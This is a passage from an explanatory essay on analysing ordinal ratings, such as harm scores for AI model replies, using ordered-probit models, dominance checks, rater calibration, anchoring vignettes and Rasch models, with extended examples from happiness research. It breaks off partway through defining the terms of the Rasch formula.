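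In another example, Vuorre compared the ratings of two films. A t test put one film 0.14 standard deviations above the other, while an ordered-probit model with unequal spreads put it 0.20 below, and both differences were statistically significant. He admits that he cherry-picked the pair and that nobody knows how often the two methods disagree in practice. The examples show that averaging can reverse the order of two items, but a tester can't infer from them that a particular published average is likely to have done so.

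### Missed differences between language systems

A more common error may be missing a real difference. In *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, Howcroft and Rieser (2021) measured statistical power, the probability that a test detects a real difference, for experiments in which people rate computer-generated text.

They fitted ordered-probit models to existing human ratings of qualities such as fluency and naturalness to estimate realistic thresholds and amounts of variation. They used these estimates to simulate ratings for pairs of systems with a known true difference. Each text had 3 or 10 raters, and each system had 50, 100 or 500 texts. The true difference was 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 times the average distance between neighbouring thresholds. They simulated 100 experiments for every combination, at low, average and high levels of variation between raters and between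 texts. They analysed each set of ratings with an ordinal model and with a linear model that treats the ratings as numbers, and counted how often each found a significant difference.

The ordinal model had more power throughout. With 50 texts it did about as well as the linear model did with 100. Its advantage was largest for small differences and high variation, and almost disappeared when variation was extremely low. Howcroft and Rieser also estimated differences between real systems, and 9 of 12 were smaller than three quarters of the distance between thresholds. Unless variation was low, an experiment with 100 texts and three ratings for each would have to use the ordinal model to get an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

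A gain like this could matter a good deal to a safety team. If a new version of a model gives slightly more dangerous replies and the team misses the increase, the team releases the new version believing that nothing has changed.

However, the simulation probably overstates the ordinal model's advantage. Howcroft and Rieser generated the ratings from an ordered-probit model, so the ordinal analysis's assumptions were correct, which is not guaranteed with real raters. Every simulated pair of systems also differed, so the results do not show how often either method finds a difference where none exists. With 100 experiments per combination, each estimate of power has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. Ordinal models plausibly need less data, but the finding that they halve the number of texts needed may not hold beyond these simulations.

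Improving the ratings themselves can also help. One of the data sets came from a repeat of an earlier evaluation, this time with clearer definitions and training for the raters, and their agreement improved. Howcroft and Rieser recommend such improvements along with larger samples and ordinal models.

### The case for ordinal regression in human-computer interaction

Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, make a similar argument for human-computer interaction. They randomly sampled 100 of the 558 papers from the field's main 2024 conference that mentioned questionnaires or Likert scales, and kept the 94 that met their criteria. Of the 527 tests on ordinal data that they could classify, 319 treated the category numbers as measurements.

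Nearly half of those 319 were nonparametric tests, which many researchers consider safe for ordinal data because they don't assume a normal distribution. One example, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, subtracts one of a person's two ratings from the other and then ranks the differences by size. A change from 1 to 3 therefore outranks a change from 4 to 5, but that order depends on the numbers used to label the categories. The Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compares separate groups, avoids this problem by ranking the ratings themselves. A safety team that has the same judge score two models on the same prompts would naturally choose the signed-rank test, and so would assume without noticing that the steps between ratings are equal.

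Syiem and Velloso recommend cumulative link models but found only ten uses of them in their sample. These models include ordered probit and ordered logit. Ordered logit uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one and gives results as odds.

In one study, people learned to assemble a puzzle in virtual reality, either by doing it or by watching an avatar. The original researchers compared mean workload ratings and found no significant differences on any subscale. A reanalysis with ordered-probit models found that people who watched an avatar of themselves reported significantly less physical demand (p = 0.019) and significantly more stress (p = 0.037) than those who did the task. Most of the watchers' physical-demand ratings were between 0 and 3, but a cluster at 13 raised their mean and hid the difference.

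This is weaker evidence than it looks, because three comparisons with the active group on each of nine subscales make 27 tests, with no correction for their number. If there were no real differences, we would still expect one or two p-values below 0.05 by chance. Syiem and Velloso also mention that a rank-based test of physical demand found no significant difference between the same two groups. The reanalysis shows that the choice of method can change a conclusion, but not that the ordinal model reached the right one.

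### When the two kinds of analysis agree

If two systems have the same latent spread and are rated with the same thresholds, the one with the higher latent mean has the higher expected rating. This holds for any placement of the thresholds and any labels in the right order. Average ratings are then a safe guide to the order of the systems, but not to the size of the gaps between them.

Unequal spreads cause less error when ratings cluster around the middle of the scale, because a wider spread then adds high ratings as well as low ones. More categories also help. Wieditz (2024), in *A brief introduction on latent variable based ordinal regression models*, considers ordinary linear analysis less problematic, and often more informative than an ordinal model, for scales with many levels, such as a pain score marked along a line.

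Safety ratings often don't meet the condition about the middle of the scale. In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, nearly all the scores for cooperation with misuse were at the bottom.

A tester can't tell from the averages alone whether an ordinal model would give a different result. Bürkner and Vuorre point out that checking whether a metric analysis is good enough often requires fitting an ordinal model, and that a researcher who has fitted one may as well use its results.

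### What ordinal models cost

Ordinal models also run short of data when ratings crowd into a few categories. Syiem and Velloso fitted an ordinal model to 90 ratings of physical demand on a scale from 0 to 10, which should have ten thresholds. The software could estimate only seven because nobody had used some of the categories. Those seven still allowed a comparison, but the ratings could not be used to estimate where the unused categories began.

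If a judge gave almost every transcript a 1, the higher thresholds would be estimated from only a handful of transcripts. A model whose ratings were all 1s would have no finite estimate for its latent mean. If its ratings were all 1s and 2s, they would provide a single proportion, which can't determine both a mean and a standard deviation. The tester could merge the rarely used categories, but would then no longer distinguish a bad reply from a catastrophic one.

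Another remedy is a Bayesian model, which combines the data with a stated assumption about which values are plausible, called a prior. Vuorre's notes include a survey of festivalgoers' moods in which nobody who had recently taken hallucinogens chose either of the two lowest categories. With a prior, he could still estimate the drugs' effect on the choice between those categories, but almost all the information in that estimate came from the prior, and the 95% interval ran from −2.0 to 3.0 standard deviations.

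The models also make assumptions. They assume a normal distribution, equal spreads by default, and usually that switching systems has the same effect at every threshold, which is called the proportional odds assumption. A filter that blocks only the most dangerous replies would violate it, because the filter would affect the step from 1 to 2 but not the step from 4 to 5. Analysts can test and relax the assumption, but Bürkner and Vuorre warn that a separate effect for each category can lead to negative probabilities in a cumulative model. To estimate separate effects, they use a different kind of ordinal model, which describes the choice between each pair of neighbouring categories.

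Fitting a threshold model can also fail. Wieditz reports that a widely used program often does not reach a solution when the model includes a term for each rater, and Syiem and Velloso warn of similar trouble when there are many categories.

Even when the model is fitted successfully, its main results are in standard deviations of an unobserved variable, which are hard to explain to a regulator. Wieditz suggests reporting the estimated probability of each category instead. For the invented systems, this would mean reporting that raters would call 2% of A's replies dangerous and 22% of B's.

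## When the order of two averages survives relabelling

Anyone who has the percentage of ratings in each category can check, without fitting a model, whether different labels would change which of two systems has the higher average. The check uses exceedance shares, which are the proportions of ratings at or above each category. On a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful), the exceedance share at 4 is the proportion of replies rated 4 or 5. One system dominates another if its exceedance share is at least as high at every category and higher at one or more, so on a harm scale the dominant system is the worse one.

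Here are the exceedance shares of three invented systems, each with 100 rated replies:

| System | Rated 2 or worse | Rated 3 or worse | Rated 4 or worse | Rated 5 | Mean, labels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Mean, labels 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E | 40% | 20% | 10% | 4% | 1.74 | 1.94 |
| F | 45% | 25% | 12% | 5% | 1.87 | 2.12 |
| G | 30% | 18% | 12% | 8% | 1.68 | 2.08 |

F dominates E because its share is higher in every column. Neither E nor G dominates the other, because G got fewer ratings of 2 or worse but twice as many 5s. Changing the top label from 5 to 10 leaves F's average above E's but moves G's average from below E's to above it.

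To see why, build the average up one step at a time. Every reply contributes at least L₁, the label of category 1. A reply rated 2 or worse adds the step from L₁ to L₂, a reply rated 3 or worse also adds the step from L₂ to L₃, and so on. If S₂ to S₅ are the exceedance shares, then

mean = L₁ + (L₂ − L₁)S₂ + (L₃ − L₂)S₃ + (L₄ − L₃)S₄ + (L₅ − L₄)S₅.

The gap between two averages is therefore the sum of the gaps between the exceedance shares, each multiplied by the size of the corresponding step. F's shares exceed E's by 5, 5, 2 and 1 percentage points. Relabelling can change the size of the steps but must keep them all positive, so F's average stays higher. G's shares differ from E's by −10, −2, +2 and +4 points, so G's average can be higher or lower than E's depending on the labels. The order of two averages holds under every relabelling exactly when one system dominates the other.

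If neither dominates, the formula shows how uneven the steps would have to be to change the order. With the first three steps equal, G's average exceeds E's once the step from 4 to 5 is more than 2.5 times the size of each of the others. Most people would accept a far larger ratio than that if category 5 includes working instructions for a weapon, so G's lower average on the usual labels is a poor reason to call it safer.

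Dominance in a sample can also arise by chance. E and F differ by only one reply at category 5, so the dominance might well disappear in a second test with new prompts.

### The share rated 4 or worse

A tester who wants a single figure can report the share rated 4 or worse, which is 10% for E and 12% for both F and G. No relabelling changes these percentages, and a reader can understand them without knowing anything about the labels. But this figure treats a 4 and a 5 as equally bad and a 1 and a 3 as equally good, so F and G tie even though G has eight ratings of 5 and F has five.

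The figure also depends on where raters set the threshold for category 4. If they had set it lower and given a 4 to the replies they rated 3, the share would be 20% for E and 18% for G, and E would look worse. If the tester publishes all the exceedance shares, readers don't have to rely on the tester's choice of category, but each share still describes the replies only at a threshold the raters chose. The ratings contain no information about which system is worse between two thresholds or beyond the last one.

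### Differences inside a category

Economists who study happiness have argued about this gap in the data for years because they rely on survey questions with few possible answers. The General Social Survey, for example, asks Americans whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. Fabian and colleagues (2024) note that the argument resembles an older one among psychometricians over Likert scales.

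In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), Bond and Lang argue that the problem goes beyond arbitrary labels. They argue that unless the spread of happiness is exactly equal in two groups, transforming happiness itself can reverse the order found with ordered probit, the threshold model described earlier.

Take two invented groups whose happiness follows bell curves. Group 1 has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. Group 2 has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so group 1 is happier on average. Now replace each person's happiness h with eʰ. Everyone keeps their place in the order, since a higher h always gives a higher eʰ. But if h has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean of eʰ is

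e^(μ + σ²/2),

which is about 2.7 for group 1 and 4.2 for group 2.

The order reverses because group 2's wider spread gives it more extremely happy people. The groups have equal shares of people above 0.9, and group 2 has the larger share above any higher level. Exponentiation stretches the top of the scale, so these people count for more in the average. Multiplying h by a constant c before exponentiating changes the strength of the stretch, and here any c above 0.32 reverses the order. If group 1 had both the higher mean and the wider spread, the transformation −e^(−ch), which stretches the bottom of the scale, would reverse the order for a large enough c.

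Bond and Lang (2016), in a draft of the same paper, prove that two bell curves with different spreads always cross in this way, and add that two spreads estimated from large samples will almost never be exactly equal. They argue that we can't tell from the data which version of the happiness scale is right, so economists can almost never rank two groups' average happiness without a further assumption.

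Transforming happiness is different from relabelling the answers. Suppose people in both groups call themselves pretty happy if h is between 0 and 0.5, and very happy above that:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretty happy or very happy | 69% | 58% |
| Very happy | 50% | 45% |
| Mean of h | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Mean of eʰ | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Mean of eʰ among the very happy | 4.6 | 8.5 |

Group 1 dominates, so no relabelling of the three answers can give group 2 the higher average. A relabelling has to give every very happy person in both groups the same number. Exponentiation gives very happy people different numbers, which are on average nearly twice as high in group 2 as in group 1.

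Nobody observes the last row of the table, so an economist would have to infer it from the percentages by assuming a bell curve. Bond and Lang argue that the percentages themselves are evidence that the spreads differ, and that their point is therefore more than that an open-ended top category could hide anything. They are right if the bell curve is right, but nobody can check that from the survey, because with three possible answers a bell curve fits any group's percentages.

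An example in their draft shows how much the assumption can matter. In each of two groups, 55% of people are not too happy. The rest are very happy in the first group and only pretty happy in the second. The first group dominates and seems obviously happier. But a bell curve fitted to the first group has to be infinitely wide, because nobody falls between the two thresholds, and its mean is minus infinity, because more than half the group lies below the lower threshold. The second group's mean is just below the lower threshold, and so is higher. This could be a warning about ranking groups, or a sign that a bell curve is a bad description of people who are either very happy or not too happy.

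### Nine findings about happiness

In an empirical appendix testing nine well-known findings, Bond and Lang (2018) first asked whether any of the underlying comparisons would hold whatever the shape of the distributions. With three possible answers, this requires that nobody in the happier group gives the lowest answer, that nobody in the other group gives the highest, and that the share of very happy people in the happier group is at least the share of pretty happy people in the other. No comparison met the condition. In a survey of 59 countries, the only empty category was in Malaysia, where none of 1,300 people said they were not at all happy.

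They then assumed bell curves and looked for the value of c that would reverse each finding. Their benchmark was the skewness of wealth in the United States, where a few very rich people pull the average far above the median. Transformations that made happiness no more skewed than wealth were enough to reverse or eliminate nearly all of the findings. The exceptions were that disabled people are less happy than others and that married women are happier than unmarried women.

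Some of the reversals needed only mild transformations. Married men were happier than single men on the bell-curve scale, but a c of 0.32 was enough to put single men ahead. In European data, a rise in unemployment lowered average happiness 1.73 times as much as an equal rise in inflation. At a c of 0.375 the two effects were equal, and when happiness was assumed to be as skewed as wealth, unemployment appeared to raise average happiness. Nigeria ranked first among the 59 countries when Bond and Lang stretched the top of the scale and last when they stretched the bottom.

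"Eliminated" can also mean that a result became statistically insignificant without reversing. Women's happiness in the United States appears to have fallen relative to men's since the 1970s. A small transformation made this trend statistically insignificant, but reversing it took a c of −4.7 (the minus sign means stretching the bottom of the scale), which implies a distribution much more skewed than that of wealth.

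Wealth may not be a sensible yardstick, since wealth, perhaps unlike happiness, can grow without any obvious limit. Bond and Lang call it a reference point rather than a guideline. They also considered only one family of transformations, so a milder transformation from another family might reverse some of the same findings.

One of the nine cases matches the invented groups above. In the Moving to Opportunity experiment, officials randomly offered families in poor areas vouchers to rent in areas with little poverty. Of those who used the vouchers, 26% said they were very happy and 17% not too happy. The estimates for comparable people without vouchers were 24% and 29%. The movers dominate, so relabelling can't reverse the result. But the people without vouchers had a wider estimated spread, and setting c to 1.33 makes the two averages equal. Bond and Lang suggest that moving may have helped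 most people while harming a few who had been extremely happy in their old neighbourhoods.

### A test for reversals by relabelling

Schröder and Yitzhaki showed in 2017 that relabelling can reverse the sign of an estimated effect on happiness. In *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (2020), Kaiser and Vendrik derive a simple test of whether this can happen in a particular case. For each boundary between two answers, the economist estimates how the factor of interest, such as income, affects the share of people below the boundary. Relabelling can reverse the factor's effect on average happiness if, and only if, these estimated effects differ in sign. With two groups and no other factors, this test is the dominance check. Schröder and Yitzhaki required dominance in underlying happiness, but Kaiser and Vendrik argue that the 2017 proof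 contains a mistake and that dominance in the answers is enough to rule out a reversal by relabelling.

Kaiser and Vendrik apply the test to the Easterlin paradox, the finding that a country's average happiness does not rise as it gets richer over time. In American data from 1973 to 2006, the shares of people who were "very happy" and "not too happy" both fell as income per person grew, the first about twice as fast as the second. If "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy" are labelled 1, 2 and 3, average happiness falls slightly. It rises if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is more than 2.11 times the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". Kaiser and Vendrik consider such a ratio plausible when there are only three answers, but no set of labels makes the rise statistically significant.

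They trace reversals to factors that have opposite effects at different points on the scale. Economic growth seems to have made some unhappy people happier and some very happy people less happy. A single average does not show this, whatever the labels are, just as G's average does not show that G gives fewer mildly harmful replies than E and more extremely harmful ones.

If every share moves in the same direction, as in the housing experiment, only a transformation inside the categories can reverse the result. Such a reversal requires the factor to have the opposite effect on people far out in one tail of the distribution. Kaiser and Vendrik call these reversals "highly speculative" because the answers give no sign of that effect. A bell curve has no upper or lower end, so with unequal spreads the effect always changes sign at some level. Kaiser and Vendrik concede that introspection doesn't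 reveal whether happiness has a maximum, but point out that human biology and the size of populations limit it in practice.

They also find it hard to believe that people answer in the way the necessary transformations imply. On a scale from 0 to 10, replacing each answer r with eʳ makes the step from 9 to 10 more than 8,000 times as large as the step from 0 to 1. They report that in German data with 11 possible answers, reversals of either kind were impossible or implausible for almost all the demographic variables they studied.

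This argument puts the burden of proof on the sceptic, which seems fair for happiness but is less reassuring for harm ratings. A long tail inside the worst category is easy to imagine, because category 5 might hold both a reply that could injure one person and a reply that could help to kill thousands. A tester who suspects a long tail can read the replies rated 5, while an economist has no similar way to examine differences among people who answer "very happy".

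Even with dominance, the relative size of two effects depends on the labels, within limits. Suppose one safety filter lowers a system's four exceedance shares by 10, 5, 2 and 1 points, and another lowers them by 5, 5, 4 and 2. The ratios of the first filter's reductions to the second's are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. A result of Kaiser and Vendrik's implies that the ratio of the two improvements in the average must lie between 0.5 and 2 under any relabelling. With the usual labels the ratio is 1.1, but someone who cares mostly about the worst replies could reasonably call the second filter nearly twice as good.

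### Even steps as a focal point

In *A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales* (2020), the philosopher Michael Plant asks how people decide what the numbers on a scale mean. He defends what he calls the cardinality thesis, that a one-point change represents, on average, the same change in feeling for different people and at different times.

Plant assumes that survey respondents want to be understood. They can't consult one another, so each has to guess how everyone else will use the scale. The economist Thomas Schelling studied such problems by asking students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if they couldn't communicate. The most common answer, noon at Grand Central Station, became the standard example of a focal point. Plant proposes that the focal point for a scale from 0 to 10 is to treat the ends as the lowest and highest levels that occur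 in practice and to make every step equal, as on scales for height and weight.

He also criticises a common defence of averaging, that differences in how people use a scale are random and cancel out in a large sample. Even if they do, everyone might share the same uneven steps, and averaging over more people would not remove that error. Even with steps of equal size, two groups could start from different levels, so that a 7 in one country represents more happiness than a 7 in another. Comparing their averages therefore also requires the levels to match, which Plant's focal point would ensure.

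The theory explains why people might use a scale evenly, but in his summary, *The Comparability of Subjective Scales*, Plant himself calls the evidence that they do "thin-ish". The theory also fits some scales better than others. Numbers from 0 to 10 look evenly spaced in a way that "very happy" and "pretty happy" don't, and Kaiser and Vendrik report that people seem to depart further from even steps when there are only three answers. On a harm scale, the worst thing that occurs in practice could be so bad that a rater who kept the steps equal would have to give nearly every reply a 1. Many raters would presumably use more of the scale for ordinary replies so that they could tell them apart.

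### How uneven the steps are in practice

Equal steps seem too strong an assumption, but some relabellings still seem more plausible than others. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, score each set of labels by how uneven its steps are, from 0 for equal steps to 1 for the most uneven labels possible. They can then find the least uneven labels that would reverse any given published result. They also ran experiments on how people use wellbeing scales, found mild departures from equal steps, and took their upper estimate of the departure as the limit of what is plausible.

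Kaiser and Lepinteur then reproduced 1,601 regressions from 72 papers on wellbeing in leading economics journals. Labels within the plausible limit could reverse the sign of about 20% of the results, and unrestricted relabelling could reverse about 60%. They describe the signs as remarkably robust to mild departures from equal steps. One in five is still a lot for a reader who wants to know the direction of an effect, although the risk is concentrated in weak results. About 94% of the estimates significant at the 0.1% level stayed significant at the 5% level under any relabelling, while estimates with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 often lost significance even within the plausible limit. Results from natural experiments were also less likely to reverse.

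Relative sizes were much less stable under relabelling. Economists use wellbeing data to estimate how much extra income would make up for losing a job, and plausible labels could change the estimate by a factor of ten. In 14 other papers on subjects such as trust and attitudes to risk, signs reversed about as often as in the wellbeing papers.

These figures concern relabelling. To draw conclusions about underlying happiness, Kaiser and Lepinteur must also make an assumption about differences within categories. In their example of how it could fail, a treatment moves a few people into a higher category but makes most people slightly less happy, though not enough to change their answers. The average answer rises while average happiness falls. They give evidence that the assumption is reasonable for wellbeing, but accept that without it Bond and Lang's conclusion nearly always holds.

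Their method would suit safety ratings, but the 20% figure would not apply, because it depends on how people use wellbeing scales and on the kinds of effect that economists study. A safety team would have to measure how unevenly its own raters use its scale.

### Medians and other percentiles

Transforming happiness, like relabelling, leaves the same person in the middle. The two invented groups have median happiness of 0.5 and 0.3, and after exponentiation the medians are 1.65 and 1.35, so group 1 stays ahead. Kaiser and Lepinteur credit Chen and colleagues (2022) and Bloem and Oswald (2022) with pointing out that this makes estimates of the median more robust. Median regression estimates how the median changes with factors such as income, as ordinary regression does for the mean. Kaiser and Lepinteur still focus on the mean because many economic and policy questions are mainly about means.

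If the median replies of two systems fall in different categories and raters apply the same thresholds to both, the order of the medians is certain, even if harm varies widely within each category. If both medians fall in the same category, ranking them requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution. E, F and G all have a median rating of 1, so comparing their medians would not help a safety team.

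The same reasoning works for any percentile. When each system's 100 replies are ordered from least to most harmful, the 95th has a rating of 4 for E and 5 for G, so G's is worse on every version of the harm scale. The 65th has a rating of 2 for E and 1 for G, so there E's is worse. A tester who reports a percentile therefore has to decide which replies matter most. The 95th percentile is closer to what most safety teams worry about, but with 100 replies it depends on only a few ratings.

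## Raters who use the same scale differently

Exceedance shares and percentiles don't depend on which numbers label the categories, but comparing them between two systems still assumes that the same thresholds produced both sets of ratings. This assumption often fails with human raters, who differ in how they use a scale and in what they consider harmful.

### Four kinds of difference

Suppose five people rate the same five replies from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful). Ana thinks the replies belong at 15, 35, 55, 65 and 85 on an invented harm scale from 0 to 100. The others agree, except that Elif puts the second reply at 75.

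| Rater | Thresholds | Ratings of the five replies | Difference from Ana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | |
| Ben | 10, 30, 50, 70 | 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 | Strictness |
| Chloe | 38, 46, 54, 62 | 1, 1, 4, 5, 5 | Spread of ratings |
| Dev | 20, 40, 60, 95 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 | One threshold |
| Elif | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 1, 4, 3, 4, 5 | Opinion about the second reply |

Ben is stricter than Ana at every threshold. Chloe's thresholds are so close together that she mostly uses the ends of the scale, while a rater whose thresholds were far apart would give mostly 3s. Dev keeps the top category for catastrophes. Elif uses the scale exactly as Ana does, but the second reply is a joke about her religion, and she thinks it does more harm than Ana realises.

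*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi et al., 2025) includes this distinction in its model of safety ratings. One function describes how harmful a rater perceives an item to be, and another gives the probability that she rates it k or higher, given that perception. Elif differs from Ana in the first function, and the other three differ from Ana in the second. A single rating can't show which function differs. Ben and Elif both rate the joke higher than Ana does, and only their ratings of the other replies suggest that Ben is strict in general and Elif is not.

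If the tester draws raters at random from some population and assigns them at random, hiring more of them tends to bring the average rating closer to what the whole population would give. But that average still reflects any habit the whole population shares, such as treating some steps on the scale as larger than others.

Balanced assignment means that the same raters, in the same proportions, rate both systems. Ben's strictness then affects both averages and roughly cancels when we compare them, except where ratings cluster at an end of the scale. Differences in how widely raters spread their scores don't cancel. Suppose that on a scale where 5 means safe, one rater gives system A a 1 and system B a 5, while two others give A a 4 and B a 3. The averages are 3.0 for A and 3.7 for B, although two of the three raters consider A safer. If the first rater just tends to use the ends of the scale,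 that habit has outweighed the other two raters' judgments. Converting her scores to ranks would prevent this, but would also discard the size of the gap, which matters if she noticed something dangerous in A.

Neither remedy removes real disagreement about harm. Balanced assignment only ensures that the same disagreement enters both averages.

### An order reversed by the assignment of raters

Unbalanced assignment can reverse the order of two systems even when every rater agrees on it. Here a strict rater and a lenient rater score two systems on a scale where higher is safer:

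| System | Strict rater's score | Lenient rater's score | Share of ratings from the strict rater | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 5 | 80% | 3.4 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 20% | 3.6 |

A's average is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.4, and B's is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.6. B comes out ahead, although both raters scored A a full point higher. The strict rater scores each system 2 points lower than the other rater does, and supplies 80% of A's ratings but only 20% of B's, so the assignment alone moves the comparison by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points in B's favour. If each rater supplied half of each system's ratings, the averages would be 4 for A and 3 for B.

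Such an imbalance could arise by accident, for example if a company hired new raters between testing one model and the next. Collecting more ratings in the same proportions would reduce the random error but leave the bias. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, make this point about LLM judges, which also differ in strictness. They simulated evaluations of 30 models under six ways of scheduling the comparisons. In the unbalanced schedules, even with the largest samples, simple averages of scores levelled off well short of the accuracy of a statistical model that corrected for the judges' biases. The size of the gap depends on the biases in the simulation, but the arithmetic above predicts the levelling-off.

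If the tester knows who gave each rating, she can subtract each rater's score for B from that rater's score for A and average the differences, which gives A a lead of 1. This requires raters who scored both systems. If the strict rater had scored only A and the lenient rater only B, the averages would be 3 for A and 4 for B, and no calculation could separate the difference between the systems from the difference between the raters.

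### Ratings that rise over time

A rater's thresholds can also change over time. The main study of rating inflation, *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020), examined an online marketplace where employers hire freelancers for tasks such as programming and then rate them from 1 to 5 stars. The average rating rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of jobs with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85%. Ratings also rose in the four other marketplaces for which the paper has data.

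The freelancers might have become better, so the researchers looked for other measures of satisfaction that were less likely to inflate, including employers' written comments. They trained a model on comments from an early period to predict the stars from the text, then applied it to later comments. The predictions estimate how many stars later employers would have given under the old standards, so the gap between the actual and predicted ratings estimates inflation. That gap accounted for more than half of the increase in ratings over six years. An earlier version of the study, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), attributed at least 35% to 45% of the increase to lower standards. Both estimates are too low if the comments also became kinder. A cruder check also suggests that standards fell. Employers who called a piece of work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

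The site also began asking employers for private ratings, which it promised not to show to freelancers or other employers. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28.4% gave at least four stars in public. Over the next few months, private ratings fell while public ratings of the same jobs rose slightly.

After ten months the site started publishing averages of the private ratings, in batches, so that freelancers usually couldn't tell who had given which rating. The private ratings began to rise immediately, although the tone of the written comments changed little. Filippas and colleagues infer that employers inflate ratings at least partly to avoid harming the freelancer, since fear of retaliation can't explain a rise in ratings that are nearly anonymous. This motive also explains why inflation continues. Once most freelancers have five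 stars, a three does more damage than it used to, so employers become even more reluctant to give one.

Rating inflation can distort comparisons even between systems rated in the same month. If it raised every rating by half a point, only comparisons across time would be wrong, such as this year's ratings against last year's. But a uniform shift can't last on a scale with a top category, because a 5 can't be raised. Replies that would once have received a 4 and a 5 both receive a 5, and this compression hides differences between systems. When 85% of ratings are perfect, the average mostly reflects how often something went badly enough for a rater to complain.

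Suppose a safety team's average rating rises from 3.8 to 4.3 over two years. The systems may have become safer, or the raters may have become more generous. The team can check by mixing some old replies into the new batches without telling the raters. If those replies averaged 3.8 originally and average 4.2 now, changed standards account for about 0.4 of the 0.5-point rise.

We are less sure how much of this inflation to expect in safety ratings. Filippas and colleagues expect less of it where ratings are impersonal, such as product reviews on Amazon. A paid annotator who gives a chatbot's reply a low score doesn't damage anyone's livelihood, but an expert who grades companies and knows people who work there may be in a position closer to the employers'.

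### Standardising within each rater

A simple correction for strictness is to replace each rating with its distance from the rater's own average, measured in her own standard deviations:

z = (rating − rater's mean) / rater's standard deviation.

In the assignment example, each system has 100 ratings. The strict rater gives 80 threes and 20 twos, so her mean is 2.8 and her standard deviation is 0.4. Standardizing turns her 3 into +0.5 and her 2 into −2. The lenient rater gives 20 fives and 80 fours, so his 5 becomes +2 and his 4 becomes −0.5. The averages are now +0.8 for A and −0.8 for B, which is the right order.

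The subtraction removes strictness and the division removes differences in spread, but only if all the raters saw replies that were equally safe on average and equally varied. In this example, the strict rater mostly saw replies from A, the safer system, which raised her mean, so the correction removed part of A's lead along with her strictness. Each rater puts A ahead of B by 2.5 standard deviations, but the systems' corrected averages differ by only 1.6. If one rater had seen only A's replies and the other only B's, and each rater's ratings had varied at least a little, both systems would average exactly 0, however different they were.

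Standardising can hide a trend in the same way. A team that standardises each month's ratings separately will remove both rating inflation and real improvement from its results.

The method also doesn't help with a rater like Dev, who differs from Ana at only one threshold. Some of his 4s would be 5s if he used her thresholds and some wouldn't, and shifting or stretching his ratings can't separate the two groups. Mishra and colleagues cite research that found people's miscalibration is often too complex for such corrections.

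### Anchoring vignettes

A fixed reference point would remove the need for every rater to see a comparable sample. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) developed one for surveys in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. Respondents rated how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, choosing one of five answers from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". They then answered the same question about invented people described in short passages called anchoring vignettes. In one, Moses lacks clean drinking water, can't vote, believes that nobody in the government cares, and suffers in silence. Since everyone reads the same description, differences in how they rate Moses should show differences in how they use the five answers.

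King and colleagues tried this in 2002 on 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones. In the uncorrected answers, the Mexicans reported less say in government than the Chinese, although Mexican voters had recently removed the ruling party in an election widely regarded as free and fair. The correction put the Mexicans above the Chinese, about 40% of whom had rated their own say below that of Moses.

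A safety team could do the same with reference replies. Suppose every rater scores a mildly, a moderately and a severely harmful reply, along with a new reply. One rater gives the references 2, 3 and 5, and another gives them 1, 2 and 4. Both give the new reply a 3, which ties with the moderate reference for the first rater but falls between the moderate and severe references for the second. The team would record these positions instead of the two 3s. A new reply can fall below, between or above the references, or tie with one of them, which makes seven possible positions. The positions are still ordinal, and some are ambiguous when a rater gives two references the same score. King and colleagues also offer an ordered-probit model in which thresholds depend on characteristics such as age and country, so that only a sample of people has to rate the vignettes.

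The method makes two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that people use the scale the same way for the vignettes as for themselves. *Vignette equivalence* means that everyone perceives a vignette as representing the same level of the thing measured, apart from random error. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* tested both with data on people aged 50 and over in eight countries in Africa and Asia. Both assumptions failed between countries, where researchers most want to use the method, though vignette equivalence held within some of them. A study of patients' quality of life, *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, describes a partial trade-off between the two assumptions. Detailed descriptions help everyone understand a vignette the same way, but they also make the invented patient less like the respondent, who may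 then judge the patient by a different standard.

Response consistency is probably easier to achieve in safety testing, because the reference replies and the new replies are of the same kind. Vignette equivalence is harder. If one of the references were the joke about Elif's religion, her higher rating of it would look like strictness, and the correction would make her seem less worried about everything else. A team therefore needs references whose harm few people would dispute.

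### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model uses all the ratings to estimate the strictness of every rater and the harmfulness of every item together. It extends the Rasch model that the HarmBench analysis used. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, applied it to social media comments, which people rated on ten questions. Its formula is

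log(pₙᵢⱼₖ / pₙᵢⱼ₍ₖ₋₁₎) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ.

On the left, pₙᵢⱼₖ is the probability that rater j gives comment n a rating of k on question i. Dividing it by the probability of the next lower rating gives the odds of k against k − 1, and the formula describes the logarithm of those odds. The terms on the right are:

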